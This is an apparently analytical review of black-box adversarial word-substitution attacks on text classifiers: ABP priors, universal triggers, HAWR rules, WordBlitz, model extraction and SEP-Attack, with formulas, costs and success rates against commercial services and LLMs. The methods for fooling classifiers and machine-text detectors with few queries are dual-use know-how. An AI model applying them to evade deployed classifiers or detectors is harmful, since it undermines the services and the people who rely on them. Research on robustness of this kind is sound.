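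The tradeoff is different for an attacker who uses a commercial service. Zang and colleagues measured about one second per query to Microsoft's service, at about $0.20 per 100 queries. Saving 160 queries there would save nearly three minutes and 32 cents per text, while the Gaussian process runs on the attacker's own computer. But the Gaussian process still has to learn each text from scratch, and it uses its first queries in every block on random alterations. An attacker who had gathered substitution statistics in advance could choose those alterations more carefully.

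## Substitution statistics collected from a dataset in advance

Some substitutions work on many texts. If replacing "dull" with "muted" often makes a classifier less sure that a review is negative, an attacker can try that swap first in the next negative review and leave the other candidates untested. BufferSearch records how substitutions perform as it attacks one text after another. A dataset prior gives the attacker this information before the first attack.

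Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, build their prior by running PWWS on about 10,000 texts and recording the replacements it makes. They compute a score for each pair of words from these records, called the Adversarial Boosting Preference (ABP), and use the scores to guide their own attacks.

### How ABP scores a substitution

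The score for replacing a word w with a synonym w′ is a product of two numbers:

A(w, w′) = P(w, w′) × I(w, w′)

The preference P is the share of w's occurrences at which the attack chose w′:

P(w, w′) = N(w, w′) / N(w)

The influence I is the average drop in the victim model's output for the correct label y when w′ replaces w and the rest of the text stays the same:

I(w, w′) = Σ [f(y|x) − f(y|x′)] / N(w, w′)

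Yu and colleagues keep separate scores for each class because an attacker will usually want to replace "good" in positive reviews and "bad" in negative ones.

Suppose that "dull" occurs 200 times in the negative reviews of the sample, and PWWS replaced it 100 times.

| Replacement for "dull" | Times chosen | Preference | Average drop | ABP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lacklustre | 60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
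| muted | 30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| boring | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

PWWS chose "lacklustre" twice as often as "muted", but "muted" gets the higher score because it had four times the effect.

N(w, w′) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the score equals the total drop from the swap divided by the number of times w occurs. For "muted", the total drop is 30 × 0.40 = 12, and the score is 12 / 200 = 0.060. The score is therefore the average drop per occurrence of w, counting the drop as zero wherever the attack did something else.

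The formula does not adjust for small samples. If a word occurs only once and replacing it lowered the output by 0.5, it scores 0.5 and ranks far above "dull". This may be why "bonehead" has one of the highest scores in positive reviews, where it is unlikely to be common.

### Changing a text without any queries

The simplest ABP attack never queries the victim model. It gives each word the score of its best replacement, sorts the words by that score, and replaces the top 25%. In the 12-word review "A dull plot, stale jokes and a wooden lead sink this film", the highest scores might be 0.06 for "dull", 0.04 for "stale" and 0.03 for "sink", so the attack would replace those three words.

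With a prior built on the victim model itself, this attack fooled BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 63.0% of SST texts (short texts from film reviews) and 68.3% of MR texts. The IMDB figure is less impressive than it looks because a quarter of an average 253-word review is about 63 words, while PWWS changed only 2.6% of the words, or about seven.

The usual way to attack without queries is a universal trigger, a fixed phrase that the attacker adds to every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the phrase t that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong label ỹ over many texts x:

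t* = argmin over t of E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

The search starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the". It uses the victim model's gradients to find words that lower the loss on a batch of texts, swaps them in, and repeats this on new batches. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%.

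Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on three victim models, including ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT. The table lists the trigger's success rate first, then that of the query-free ABP attack.

| Victim model | IMDB | SST | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 39.1% → 98.7% | 78.4% → 63.0% | 80.6% → 68.3% |
| ALBERT | 82.4% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 73.4% | 99.2% → 78.6% |
| Recurrent network | 96.7% → 99.9% | 95.3% → 62.0% | 99.7% → 84.6% |

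Triggers did better on short texts, where a few added words make up a large share of the input. They are also much easier to notice. Ten volunteers judged 50 MR texts in each version and rated 15.2% of those with triggers as natural, compared with 70.8% for ABP and 86.5% for the unaltered texts. One defence against triggers, *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), detects them using honeypots, which are weaknesses planted on purpose.

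*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) looks for trigger phrases that read more like ordinary English. The paper reports that triggers made on a recurrent network lowered BERT's accuracy by 14% to 51%. But in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, natural triggers made on BERT caused it to misclassify only 20.1% of MR texts, and the volunteers rated 38.1% of the results as natural.

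ABP can produce bad English too. In a review beginning "Oliveira seems to pursue silent film representation", it replaced "seems" with "ostensibly", which leaves the sentence without a main verb. ABP's candidates for each word are its 30 nearest neighbours in a word-vector space, and some are a different part of speech from the original word.

### Using the scores to guide a search

The second ABP attack adds a few queries and usually changes far fewer words:

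1. **Greedy search.** Replace the highest-scoring word with its best candidate and query the victim model. If the label hasn't changed, replace the next word and query again.
2. **Guided walk.** If the label still hasn't changed after every word has had its turn, pick up to two words at random, favouring those with high scores. Give each a random candidate, again favouring high scores, and query. Repeat up to 100 times.
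3. **Pruning.** Once the label has changed, put back up to two original words, mostly ones with low scores, and query. Keep them if the text still fools the model. Make up to 20 attempts, and stop early if only one changed word is left.

In the 12-word review, replacing "dull" might not change the label, but replacing "stale" as well might. That takes two queries. The attack then restores "dull" and queries the model again. If the label is still wrong, the attack ends after three queries with only "stale" replaced.

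The guided walk picks each word with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores, counting negative ones as zero. If the other words in the example contribute 0.03, they and "dull", "stale" and "sink" bring the sum to 0.16, and the attack picks "dull" with probability 0.06 ÷ 0.16, or about 38%. It would then replace "dull" with "muted" about 66% of the time, "lacklustre" 33% and "boring" 1%.

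The greedy search needs no ranking queries, which removes n from the formula n + m × K, and it tests only one candidate for each word, which reduces K to 1. The number of queries therefore equals the number of words replaced, and the length of the text hardly matters as long as a few replacements are enough. The table compares PWWS with the guided attack.

| Victim model and test set | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
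|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 88.9% → 89.3% | 10.7% → 11.9% | 398 → 25 |
| BERT, SST | 88.7% → 85.4% | 12.0% → 13.3% | 362 → 28 |
| BERT, IMDB | 100.0% → 99.9% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 4,681 → 28 |
| ALBERT, MR | 94.4% → 94.7% | 11.5% → 10.6% | 391 → 17 |
| ALBERT, SST | 97.3% → 92.5% | 11.0% → 12.1% | 357 → 20 |
| ALBERT, IMDB | 86.2% → 97.0% | 4.5% → 4.6% | 4,680 → 42 |
| Recurrent network, MR | 98.5% → 95.0% | 10.4% → 10.8% | 392 → 16 |
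| Recurrent network, SST | 98.4% → 89.7% | 12.0% → 12.8% | 358 → 25 |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 100.0% → 100.0% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 4,690 → 22 |

With up to 30 candidates to test for every word, PWWS needed nearly three times as many queries on MR and IMDB here as in the 2022 rerun. Yu and colleagues didn't test TextFooler, but the guided attack still used 78% fewer queries on MR and 96% fewer on IMDB than TextFooler did in the 2022 rerun. However, TextFooler also has to satisfy stricter checks on meaning and grammar.

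Most of the benefit comes from the first few queries. Against BERT on MR, greedy search alone succeeded on 85.2% of texts with an average of three queries, but changed 15.1% of the words. The guided walk raised the success rate to 89.3% and the average to 14 queries. If the averages include failed attacks, nearly all of the 11 extra queries went to texts on which the attack failed. These were 10.7% of the texts, and 100 attempts on each adds 10.7 queries to the overall average. Pruning took another 11 queries and reduced the share of changed words from 16.0% to 11.9%.

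With a budget of four queries, the guided attack succeeded on 71.6% of MR texts, compared with 2.3% for the particle swarm and none for PWWS. The guided attack also works in the hard-label setting once the prior exists, because all three steps check only whether the label has changed. However, building the prior with PWWS requires scores.

### Pooling statistics from several models and datasets

The prior is a set of counts and averages, so an attacker can combine priors from several sources. Yu and colleagues add up the counts of each word and each replacement, and average the drops over all the models.

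Pooling can change which replacement ranks first. Suppose that "dull" also appeared 200 times in the inputs to a second model, and that PWWS chose "muted" 10 times there with an average drop of 0.20, and "lacklustre" 80 times with an average drop of 0.15. The pooled scores are (12 + 2) ÷ 400 = 0.035 for "muted" and (6 + 12) ÷ 400 = 0.045 for "lacklustre". "Lacklustre" now ranks first, even though "muted" works better against the first model.

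The table shows how the source of the prior affected attacks on BERT. The first three result columns give the success rate of the guided attack, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Source of the prior | IMDB | SST | MR | MR without queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, same dataset | 99.9% (28) | 85.4% (28) | 89.3% (25) | 68.3% |
| Three models, same dataset | 99.8% (31) | 89.3% (27) | 92.3% (24) | 64.7% |
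| BERT, three datasets | 100.0% (32) | 96.0% (18) | 94.9% (20) | 71.6% |
| Three models, three datasets | 100.0% (33) | 97.5% (19) | 95.8% (21) | 66.7% |

On short texts, adding datasets helped the guided attack more than adding models did, probably because more text covers more words. Adding models made the query-free attack worse. That attack gets only one try, so it needs the victim model's own weak points at the top of the list. The guided attack can recover from a poor first choice and benefits from more options, but it then changes slightly more words. On MR, the share of changed words rose from 11.9% to 13.6% with the largest pool.

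### What the prior costs to build

The published averages leave out the queries that PWWS makes while building the prior. The MR prior used 9,662 texts, 8,662 from the training set and 1,000 from an unused part of the test set. At 398 queries each, that comes to about 3.8 million queries. If all of them go to the victim model, the guided attack, which saves 398 − 25 = 373 queries per text, has to attack about 10,300 texts to make up for them.

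In general, if the sample has N texts, PWWS uses q queries per text and the guided attack uses g, then

texts needed to break even = N × q / (q − g)

When g is much smaller than q, this is only slightly more than N. For IMDB, the prior takes 46.8 million queries instead of 3.8 million, but the attacker again breaks even at about 10,000 texts. An attacker who would otherwise use TextFooler on MR, at 115 queries per text, saves only 90 queries per text and needs about 43,000 texts to break even.

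Few attackers have that many texts to alter. At the price and speed that Zang and colleagues measured for Microsoft's service, 3.8 million queries would cost about $7,700 and take more than six weeks.

A smaller sample takes less work to process but gives a weaker prior. On MR, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so most of the gain came from the first few thousand texts.

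### Building the prior on a local model

An attacker can avoid these queries by running PWWS on a surrogate model, but this takes a lot of computing time. Based on the published averages, the nine priors in the largest pool took about 163 million model runs. This approach helps only if statistics from one model are useful against another.

The query-free attack gives a direct answer for MR, because the altered text depends on nothing but the prior.

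| Prior built on | Success against BERT | Against ALBERT | Against the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.3% | 57.5% | 49.7% |
| ALBERT | 48.2% | 78.6% | 51.5% |
| Recurrent network | 44.7% | 56.3% | 84.6% |

Using another model's prior lowered the success rate by 20 to 35 percentage points. Results for triggers varied more. A trigger made on ALBERT worked on 99.2% of texts against ALBERT but only 0.8% against BERT, while one made on the recurrent network worked on 45.1% against BERT.

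There is much less evidence for the guided attack. Yu and colleagues test its altered texts on other models, but the search that produces those texts queries the same model on which the prior was built. Every pooled prior in the appendices includes statistics from the victim model, and the headline figure of 25 queries on MR also depends on a prior built on the victim model.

The only clear test of a guided search with a prior from other models is an attack on Amazon's commercial sentiment service. With a prior pooled from three local models and three datasets, the guided attack fooled the service on 48 of 50 MR texts (96%). PWWS needed about 500 queries per text against the same service, and the particle swarm needed about 1,500. However, 48 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 99%, and the attacker had thousands of labelled film reviews similar to the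 ones under attack.

### When the prior comes from the wrong texts

Yu and colleagues also built priors on one dataset and used them on another. The table gives the guided attack's success rate against BERT, with the query-free attack's rate in brackets.

| Prior built on | Attack on IMDB | Attack on SST | Attack on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.9% (98.7%) | 75.5% (41.8%) | 75.6% (47.0%) |
| SST | 97.6% (90.3%) | 85.4% (63.0%) | 88.1% (68.2%) |
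| MR | 98.1% (87.2%) | 93.9% (69.5%) | 89.3% (68.3%) |

The MR prior worked better on SST than SST's own prior. SST consists of sentences from the MR collection and phrases cut from them, so the two datasets belong to nearly the same domain, and the MR sample may have contained some of the SST test sentences. The SST texts are also shorter, with about 100,000 words in ten thousand texts, compared with about 190,000 words in the MR sample.

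The IMDB prior was collected from far more text than the others but did worst on short texts. PWWS changes only about seven words in a long review, so the prior probably misses many moderately useful swaps, which may be the only ones available in a short sentence.

All three datasets consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, which makes this an easy test of generalisation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ABP performs poorly when texts from the right domain are scarce or unavailable. A word that never occurs in the sample has no score, and the guided walk never selects it, even if the victim model depends on it heavily.

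*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ABP on a different task, fooling a detector of machine-generated text. ABP used 785 queries and succeeded on 75.7% of texts, while PWWS used 1,198 queries and succeeded on 61.5%. That is a 34% reduction in queries, compared with more than 90% on film reviews. TextFooler needed only 691 queries and succeeded on 72.3% of texts. ABP also changed 14.6% of the words, more than twice as many as TextFooler. The texts averaged 623 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the signs of machine writing are probably spread over many of them. When no small set of replacements can change the label, a greedy search that makes one query per replacement can take hundreds of queries.

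### Replacement rules from an ensemble of models

An earlier method measures every substitution directly instead of running an ordinary attack. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, collect what they call highly transferable adversarial word replacement rules, or HAWR. A rule might replace "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews.

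They take each training text, replace each word with each of its WordNet synonyms in turn, and record how the logits change. The logits are averages over an ensemble of six models. For a text x with correct label y, and x′ with one word replaced, the change is

[g(x; y) − g(x′; y)] + Σ over other labels z of [g(x′; z) − g(x; z)]

where g is the ensemble's logit for a label. If the positive logit falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and the negative one rises from −1.0 to −0.3, the change is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The average over all the texts in a class where the swap was possible is the rule's salience. To attack a new text, Yuan and colleagues apply the rules with the highest salience until they have changed up to 30% of the words. This takes no queries.

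HAWR and ABP measure nearly the same thing. Both average the effect of a swap over the occurrences of a word, but ABP counts a zero whenever PWWS chose another substitute. Because PWWS tests every synonym, ABP discards most of the measurements that HAWR would use. No published test compares the two under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues call their pooled version the first ensemble attack on language tasks, but HAWR had already drawn its rules from an ensemble.

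Yuan and colleagues also tried rules that need no model at all, only labelled texts. These use a form of pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z))

If half the reviews are positive and 90% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews, its PMI is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 with the positive label and 0.2 with the negative. If a synonym has 40% of its occurrences in positive reviews, its PMIs are 0.8 and 1.2. Replacing the word with the synonym in a positive review then has a salience of (1.8 − 0.8) + (1.2 − 0.2) = 2.0.

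The table gives success rates, with queries in brackets. "All models" is an average over 63 classifiers, 60 of them recurrent or convolutional networks.

| Test set and victim | HAWR rules | PMI rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, all models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% (98) | 95.8% (131) |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% (98) | 92.8% (167) |
| AG News, all models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% (176) | 82.4% (381) |
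| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% (178) | 65.5% (498) |

On MR, simple word counts achieved most of what the ensemble did. Many classifiers evidently learn accidental patterns in their training data. Neither "web" nor "network" expresses an opinion, but in the MR training set "web" occurred only in positive reviews and "network" only in negative ones, so replacing "web" with "network" became one of the rules.

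The rules were much weaker against BERT, which was not in the ensembles, although its close relative RoBERTa was. On MR they still did better than ABP, which achieved 45% to 48% against BERT with a prior from a single other model. The tests differ in their synonyms and the share of words changed, so this is only weak evidence that an ensemble makes a better prior.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure for entailment and tested the rules on three models not used in that procedure. The rules had success rates of 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4%. TextFooler achieved 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%, with about 24 queries per text.

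Fixed rules ignore the text they are applied to. In two of the news items that fooled all 63 models, the rules turned "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web". *SEP-Attack* attributes HAWR's low success to its neglect of differences in meaning between texts. In that paper's tests, with at most 15% of words changed and ten queries allowed, HAWR fooled BERT on 38.0% of MR texts, 22.4% of AG News items and 25.9% of IMDB reviews. It succeeded on 18.6% of Yelp reviews against Google's sentiment service and 9.8% against Alibaba's. Against three large language models, including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, the rates ranged from 12% to 22%. Halving the share of words the attack may change probably explains part of the decline.

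### Weight tables that change during the attack

*WordBlitz* (Li, Luo and Sun, 2024) uses advance knowledge only as a starting point and corrects it for each text. The attack works in the hard-label setting and keeps two tables of weights, one for positions in the text and one for candidate words.

The position weights come from the attention scores of a surrogate model, a recurrent network trained on the victim model's outputs. The candidate weights all start at 1, so the attack starts with information about which words to change but not about which replacements to use. ABP provides both kinds of information in advance.

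The attack first replaces highly weighted words with random candidates until the label changes. It then tries undoing or altering individual replacements, and updates the tables after each query. If the text still fools the victim model, the new word's weight rises and the position's weight falls, since the label evidently didn't depend on the word that was there. If the text no longer fools the model, the weights move the other way. The failed texts are also added to the surrogate's training data, so some of the information from these queries carries over to later texts.

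With a budget of 2,000 queries per text, WordBlitz hardly improved on TextHacker in English. Its success rate against BERT was 81.9% on IMDB and 73.7% on MR, compared with 81.5% and 73.1% for TextHacker. On three sets of Chinese reviews, it led by 6 to 10 percentage points against BERT. The Chinese candidate substitutions include characters that look or sound alike, which gives the attack more options to search and makes a good starting point more useful. With at most 1,000 queries, WordBlitz still succeeded on 79.2% of IMDB reviews.

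The budget doesn't include the queries used to label the surrogate's first training texts, and *WordBlitz* describes those texts only as a small amount of data. Removing the failed texts from the surrogate's training lowered the success rate on a set of Chinese food-delivery reviews from 60.3% to 58.1%. Li, Luo and Sun didn't test the attack without the attention-based starting weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from advance knowledge.

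## Building the altered text on surrogate models and transferring it

A dataset prior such as ABP or HAWR contains swaps that worked on other texts. A transfer attack searches for swaps that suit the text at hand, but it runs the search on surrogate models and sends the victim model only the finished text or a few alternative versions. The queries counted by both terms of the formula n + m × K therefore go to models on the attacker's own computer. The victim model receives one query per finished text, usually between one and ten in total, and the attacker needs only its label, not its scores.

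Transfer works because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. Each model has a decision boundary, which separates the texts it labels one way from those it labels another. If two models have similar boundaries, a text altered to cross one may also cross the other.

### Why altered texts often fail to transfer

Transfer is easier with images, because an attacker can follow a surrogate's gradient and shift every pixel slightly, going as far past the decision boundary as the limit on visible changes allows. *SEP-Attack* gives two reasons why this doesn't carry over to text. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't shift "dull" slightly and can only replace it with another word. Models also use different tokenisers, the programs that cut a text into the units a model reads. One model might read "lacklustre" as a single unit, another as "lack" and "lustre", and a third as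 an unknown word. A change computed for one model's units may have no equivalent in another's.

Replacing whole words avoids part of this problem, since any tokeniser can process the text, but the new word may affect each model differently. Many attacks also stop as soon as the surrogate's label changes, so the text ends up just past the surrogate's decision boundary and may not have crossed the victim's.

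*Textual Adversarial Attacking with Limited Queries* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often such texts transfer. Texts altered to fool a recurrent network also fooled BERT in 11.1% of cases on IMDB, 25.0% on SST-2 and 32.2% on SNLI, an entailment dataset. The same search run directly on BERT succeeded in 99.5%, 91.1% and 79.5% of cases. IMDB's long reviews were the easiest to attack directly but transferred worst. A long review offers many ways to change the label, so the search may settle on a combination of edits that exploits a quirk of the surrogate.

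Universal triggers can also transfer between datasets. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, phrases made for a recurrent network trained on SST lowered the accuracy of a similar network trained on IMDB by 18% to 34%. Both datasets contain film reviews, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

### Where surrogate models come from

The easiest way to get a surrogate is to train one on the same public dataset as the victim model. This is common in experiments, but companies usually train commercial classifiers on private data. An attacker can then train the surrogate on labelled texts from a related domain, or use model extraction, which means training it on texts that the victim model has labelled.

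In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues extracted four BERT classifiers by sending each one unlabelled texts, recording its probabilities, and training another copy of BERT to reproduce them. When they used the victim's own training texts, the extracted models were about as accurate as the victims. In a more realistic test, they used Amazon reviews or news articles instead.

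They then attacked the extracted models and tested the altered texts on the victim models. Their main attack uses the extracted model's gradients to find influential words and misspells them, for example by changing "oh" to "0h". The table compares this attack with TextFooler, also run on the extracted model. The number of extraction queries equals the size of the victim's training set, and the prices are Google's at the time.

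| Victim's task | Extraction queries | Price | Accuracy, victim → extracted | Misspellings that transfer | TextFooler texts that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% → 85.3% | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% → 94.1% | 35.5% | 17.3% |
| AG News topics | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% → 90.5% | 47.5% | 18.5% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% → 88.2% | 64.9% | 34.7% |

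Synonym swaps transferred much less often than misspellings. Gradients probably explain part of the difference, because DeepWordBug, which misspells words without gradients, transferred less often than the gradient attack on all four tasks. He et al. don't report how many words each attack changed, so the gradient attack may also have changed more words.

Extraction makes up for its initial queries after fewer texts than a dataset prior built on the victim model does. In the 2022 rerun, TextFooler used 342 queries per text against BERT on AG News, so the 112,000 extraction queries equal those needed to attack about 330 texts directly. On Yelp, extraction takes as many queries as attacking about 1,130 texts directly. But the TextFooler texts in the table fooled the victim less than a fifth of the time on these two datasets, while a direct attack with TextFooler usually succeeds.

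More extraction queries helped on three of the four tasks. With five times as many queries, the share of TextFooler texts that transferred rose from 34.7% to 64.4% on the blog posts and from 18.5% to 24.9% on AG News, but it stayed at about 27% on the Trustpilot reviews. Smaller extractions can give an accurate surrogate. The AG News surrogate reached 89.1% accuracy with about 11,200 queries, though the blog surrogate reached only 36.8% with about 710.

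An accurate surrogate doesn't necessarily produce attacks that transfer well. He et al. extracted several AG News classifiers into the standard version of BERT. The surrogates were all 89% to 91% accurate, but the transfer rate was 47.5% when the victim was the same version of BERT, 42.7% for BERT-large, 34.4% for XLNet and 27.7% for RoBERTa-large. A surrogate can evidently give the same answers as its victim on ordinary texts and still have different weak points.

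Extraction also works when the victim model returns only labels. The AG News surrogate was still almost as accurate, at 90.0%, but the transfer rate fell from 47.5% to 33.0%.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An altered text that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (Kwon and Lee, 2022) adapted TextFooler to fool several models at once. On film reviews, the resulting texts fooled an unseen model 71.6% of the time. Texts made on a single surrogate succeeded 19.0% of the time when the surrogate was a convolutional network, 24.3% when it was a recurrent network and 45.0% when it was BERT.

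The effect was much smaller when *SEP-Attack* later reran the ensemble method on MR. The method fooled the three victim models on only 19% to 26% of texts. The rerun allowed changes to at most 15% of the words, which is a tight limit for TextFooler. In its original test on MR, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words to fool BERT alone.

### How SEP-Attack builds its texts

SEP-Attack also uses an ensemble, but it varies the weight given to each surrogate and keeps improving the text after the first pass. To attack BERT, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network as surrogates. The attack has five steps.

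**1. Choosing the weights.** The attacker can't know in advance which surrogate most resembles the victim model, so the attack tries four sets of weights. It first generates many random weight vectors, each with one number between 0 and 1 for every surrogate. It then picks four that differ from one another, using a determinantal point process, a method for drawing varied samples. If W is the table of random vectors, the process computes K = W Wᵀ and draws a set E of vectors with probability

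P(E) = det(K_E) / det(K)

where K_E is the part of K that belongs to the chosen vectors. The determinant is large when the vectors point in different directions. With two surrogates, the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a determinant of 0.01, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9) give 0.62. The process is therefore 62 times as likely to draw the second pair. As printed, the formula divides by zero if there are more random vectors than surrogates, but the denominator doesn't affect which sets the process prefers.

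**2. Measuring confidence.** For each surrogate, the attack takes the probability of the correct label y minus the highest probability of any other label. It multiplies these margins by the weights and adds them up:

δ(X, y, w) = Σ w_n × (M_n(X, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of M_n(X, y′))

Here M_n is the probability given by surrogate n. Suppose one surrogate still classifies the text correctly, with a margin of 0.40, while another already misclassifies it, with a margin of −0.20. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, δ is 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.34, and the search concentrates on the first surrogate. With weights of 0.2 and 0.9, δ is 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, and the search concentrates on the second. The two searches can therefore produce different texts.

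**3. Ordering the words.** Like TextFooler, the attack scores each word by deleting it, but it measures the drop in δ instead of in one model's probability. The scores may be nearly equal in a long text, so the attack rescales them. It then turns them into probabilities with a softmax and uses these to draw the order of replacement, so the order can vary between rounds. The printed rescaling formula multiplies the scores by 10 to the power ⌈log₁₀(max − min)⌉. If the scores span 0.05, this multiplies them by 0.1 and makes them more alike, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign.

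**4. Changing too many words, then restoring some.** The attack replaces words in this order, choosing the synonym that most lowers δ for each, until it has changed 20% of the text. It then tries putting back each original word, restores the one that leaves δ lowest, and repeats this until no more than 15% of the words differ. In a 40-word text, it would change eight words and restore two. Restoring words corrects some ranking errors because the attack tests each word again after changing the others. It runs ten rounds for each of the four weight vectors, which gives up to 40 candidate texts.

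**5. Selecting the candidates.** A candidate may fool the ensemble only because of one exact combination of words. To detect this, the attack swaps some of the changed words for their closest synonyms, one at a time, and averages δ over these neighbouring texts, weighting all surrogates equally. If candidate A has a δ of −0.40 but its neighbours average −0.05, while candidate B has −0.25 and its neighbours average −0.22, the attack ranks B higher. It sends the ten best candidates to the victim model and succeeds if any of them changes the label.

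TextFooler stops when the label changes, but SEP-Attack, as written, always changes as many words as it is allowed to, which pushes the text further past the surrogates' decision boundaries. In an average IMDB review of 215 words, its 15% allowance is about 32 words. TextFooler changed 6.1%, or about 13 words, when it attacked BERT directly.

### Ten queries against a hundred

*SEP-Attack* used 500 texts from each dataset, with a limit of ten queries per text for its own attack and 100 for the query-based attacks. The table gives success rates against BERT. LeapAttack is a hard-label attack.

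| Test set | Kwon and Lee's method, 10 queries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries | SEP-Attack, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 19.1% | 63.1% (LeapAttack) | 70.2% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 40.5% (Blockwise Bayesian) | 58.8% |
| Yelp | 27.5% | 45.9% (TextBugger) | 93.0% |
| IMDB | 37.4% | 45.4% (Blockwise Bayesian) | 99.1% |

The results were similar against the recurrent and convolutional networks, with success rates of 63% to 64% on AG News and about 99% on IMDB. SEP-Attack had its smallest lead on MR, where it fooled the recurrent network on 78.5% of texts, compared with 76.1% for TextFooler.

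The limit of 100 queries explains much of the gap on long reviews. In its original paper's tests, the Blockwise Bayesian Attack averaged 150 to 340 queries and succeeded on at least 96% of AG News items and IMDB reviews. An attacker who can make a few hundred queries therefore gains little in success rate from SEP-Attack on IMDB and would probably do much better with a query-based attack on AG News. With a limit of ten queries, SEP-Attack was by far the strongest method in the comparison.

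The surrogate searches also take time. SEP-Attack's reported running time is about 21 seconds on AG News and 245 seconds on Yelp, apparently per text. TextFooler's 460 queries on Yelp would still take longer, about 460 seconds at the one second per query that Zang and colleagues measured for Microsoft's service.

### Commercial services and language models

The commercial tests are more realistic because the attacker didn't train the victim models. *SEP-Attack* used 100 Yelp reviews and reports success rates of 64.1% against Alibaba's sentiment service and 75.3% against Google's, compared with 93.0% against BERT. With 100 queries, the best query-based attacks reached 59.8% against Alibaba's service and 37.1% against Google's.

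The percentages fit 92 correctly classified reviews for Alibaba and 97 for Google. So SEP-Attack fooled Alibaba's service on about 59 reviews and LeapAttack on about 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger against Google's service, which SEP-Attack fooled on 73 reviews and LeapAttack on 36.

The same surrogates also worked against language models that received an instruction to classify the text.

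| Victim model | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

Kwon and Lee's method reached only 9% to 17% in these tests. The surrogates are far smaller than the language models and have different designs, so very different classifiers seem to share some weak points. However, all three language models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

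### Which parts of SEP-Attack matter

The paper presents the varied weights and the selection of candidates as important parts of the method, but both had small effects in its measurements. On AG News, the full attack succeeded on 58.8% of texts. It succeeded on 58.4% without the selection step, or about two fewer texts, and on 57.3% with ordinary random weights, or about seven fewer.

The effects look larger on Yelp, most likely because of a copying error. The comparison gives 92.7% without selection, 89.7% with random weights and 99.1% for the full attack, but the main results give the full attack 93.0% on Yelp and 99.1% on IMDB. With 93.0%, selection adds only 0.3 points and the varied weights add 3.3.

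Another test in *SEP-Attack*, which varies how many neighbours the selection step examines, supports the lower figure. On Yelp, success was 93.0% both with no neighbours and with the chosen setting of 2% of the text length. That setting gives texts of up to 50 words one neighbour and an average Yelp review four, so the step has little information to work with.

Changing more than 15% of the words and then restoring some had a much larger effect. When the attack changed up to 17.5% of the words before cutting back to 15%, it succeeded on 50.2% of AG News items and 86.7% of Yelp reviews. Raising the initial limit from 17.5% to 20% added 8.6 percentage points on AG News and 6.3 on Yelp. Raising it to 22.5% added only about one more point and took longer.

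The paper doesn't compare the attack with a simple control, such as ten versions of each text with 15% of the words replaced by random synonyms, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack's success comes from the surrogates and how much from changing many words and trying ten times.

### Shared training data and changed meanings

*SEP-Attack* doesn't state what data the surrogates were trained on, but they almost certainly learned the same dataset as the victim, and probably from the same training texts. BERT, the recurrent network and the convolutional network each serve as the victim in one test and as a surrogate in others, and the paper lists a single accuracy for each model on each dataset. Sharing training data with the victim is the most favourable condition for transfer, but an outside attacker rarely has that data. This may be one reason why success was lower against the commercial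 services.

The accuracies on MR are also surprisingly high. BERT scored 96.7% and the convolutional network 94.6%, whereas Jin and colleagues measured 86.0% for BERT. The higher scores may be due to test sentences in the training data.

SEP-Attack has weak checks on whether the altered text keeps its meaning. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, takes the replacements from a synonym list, and limits the share of changed words. The paper reports no similarity scores or human ratings, and some of its published examples don't seem equivalent to the originals. An "engaging" story became an "implicate" story, "personal circumstances" became "personal screenplays", and "great" pho, a noodle soup, became "whopping" pho. In a positive film review, "good performances" became "adequate performances", which weakens the praise. A human reader might no longer give some of these texts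 their original label, in which case the classifier's new answer isn't an error.

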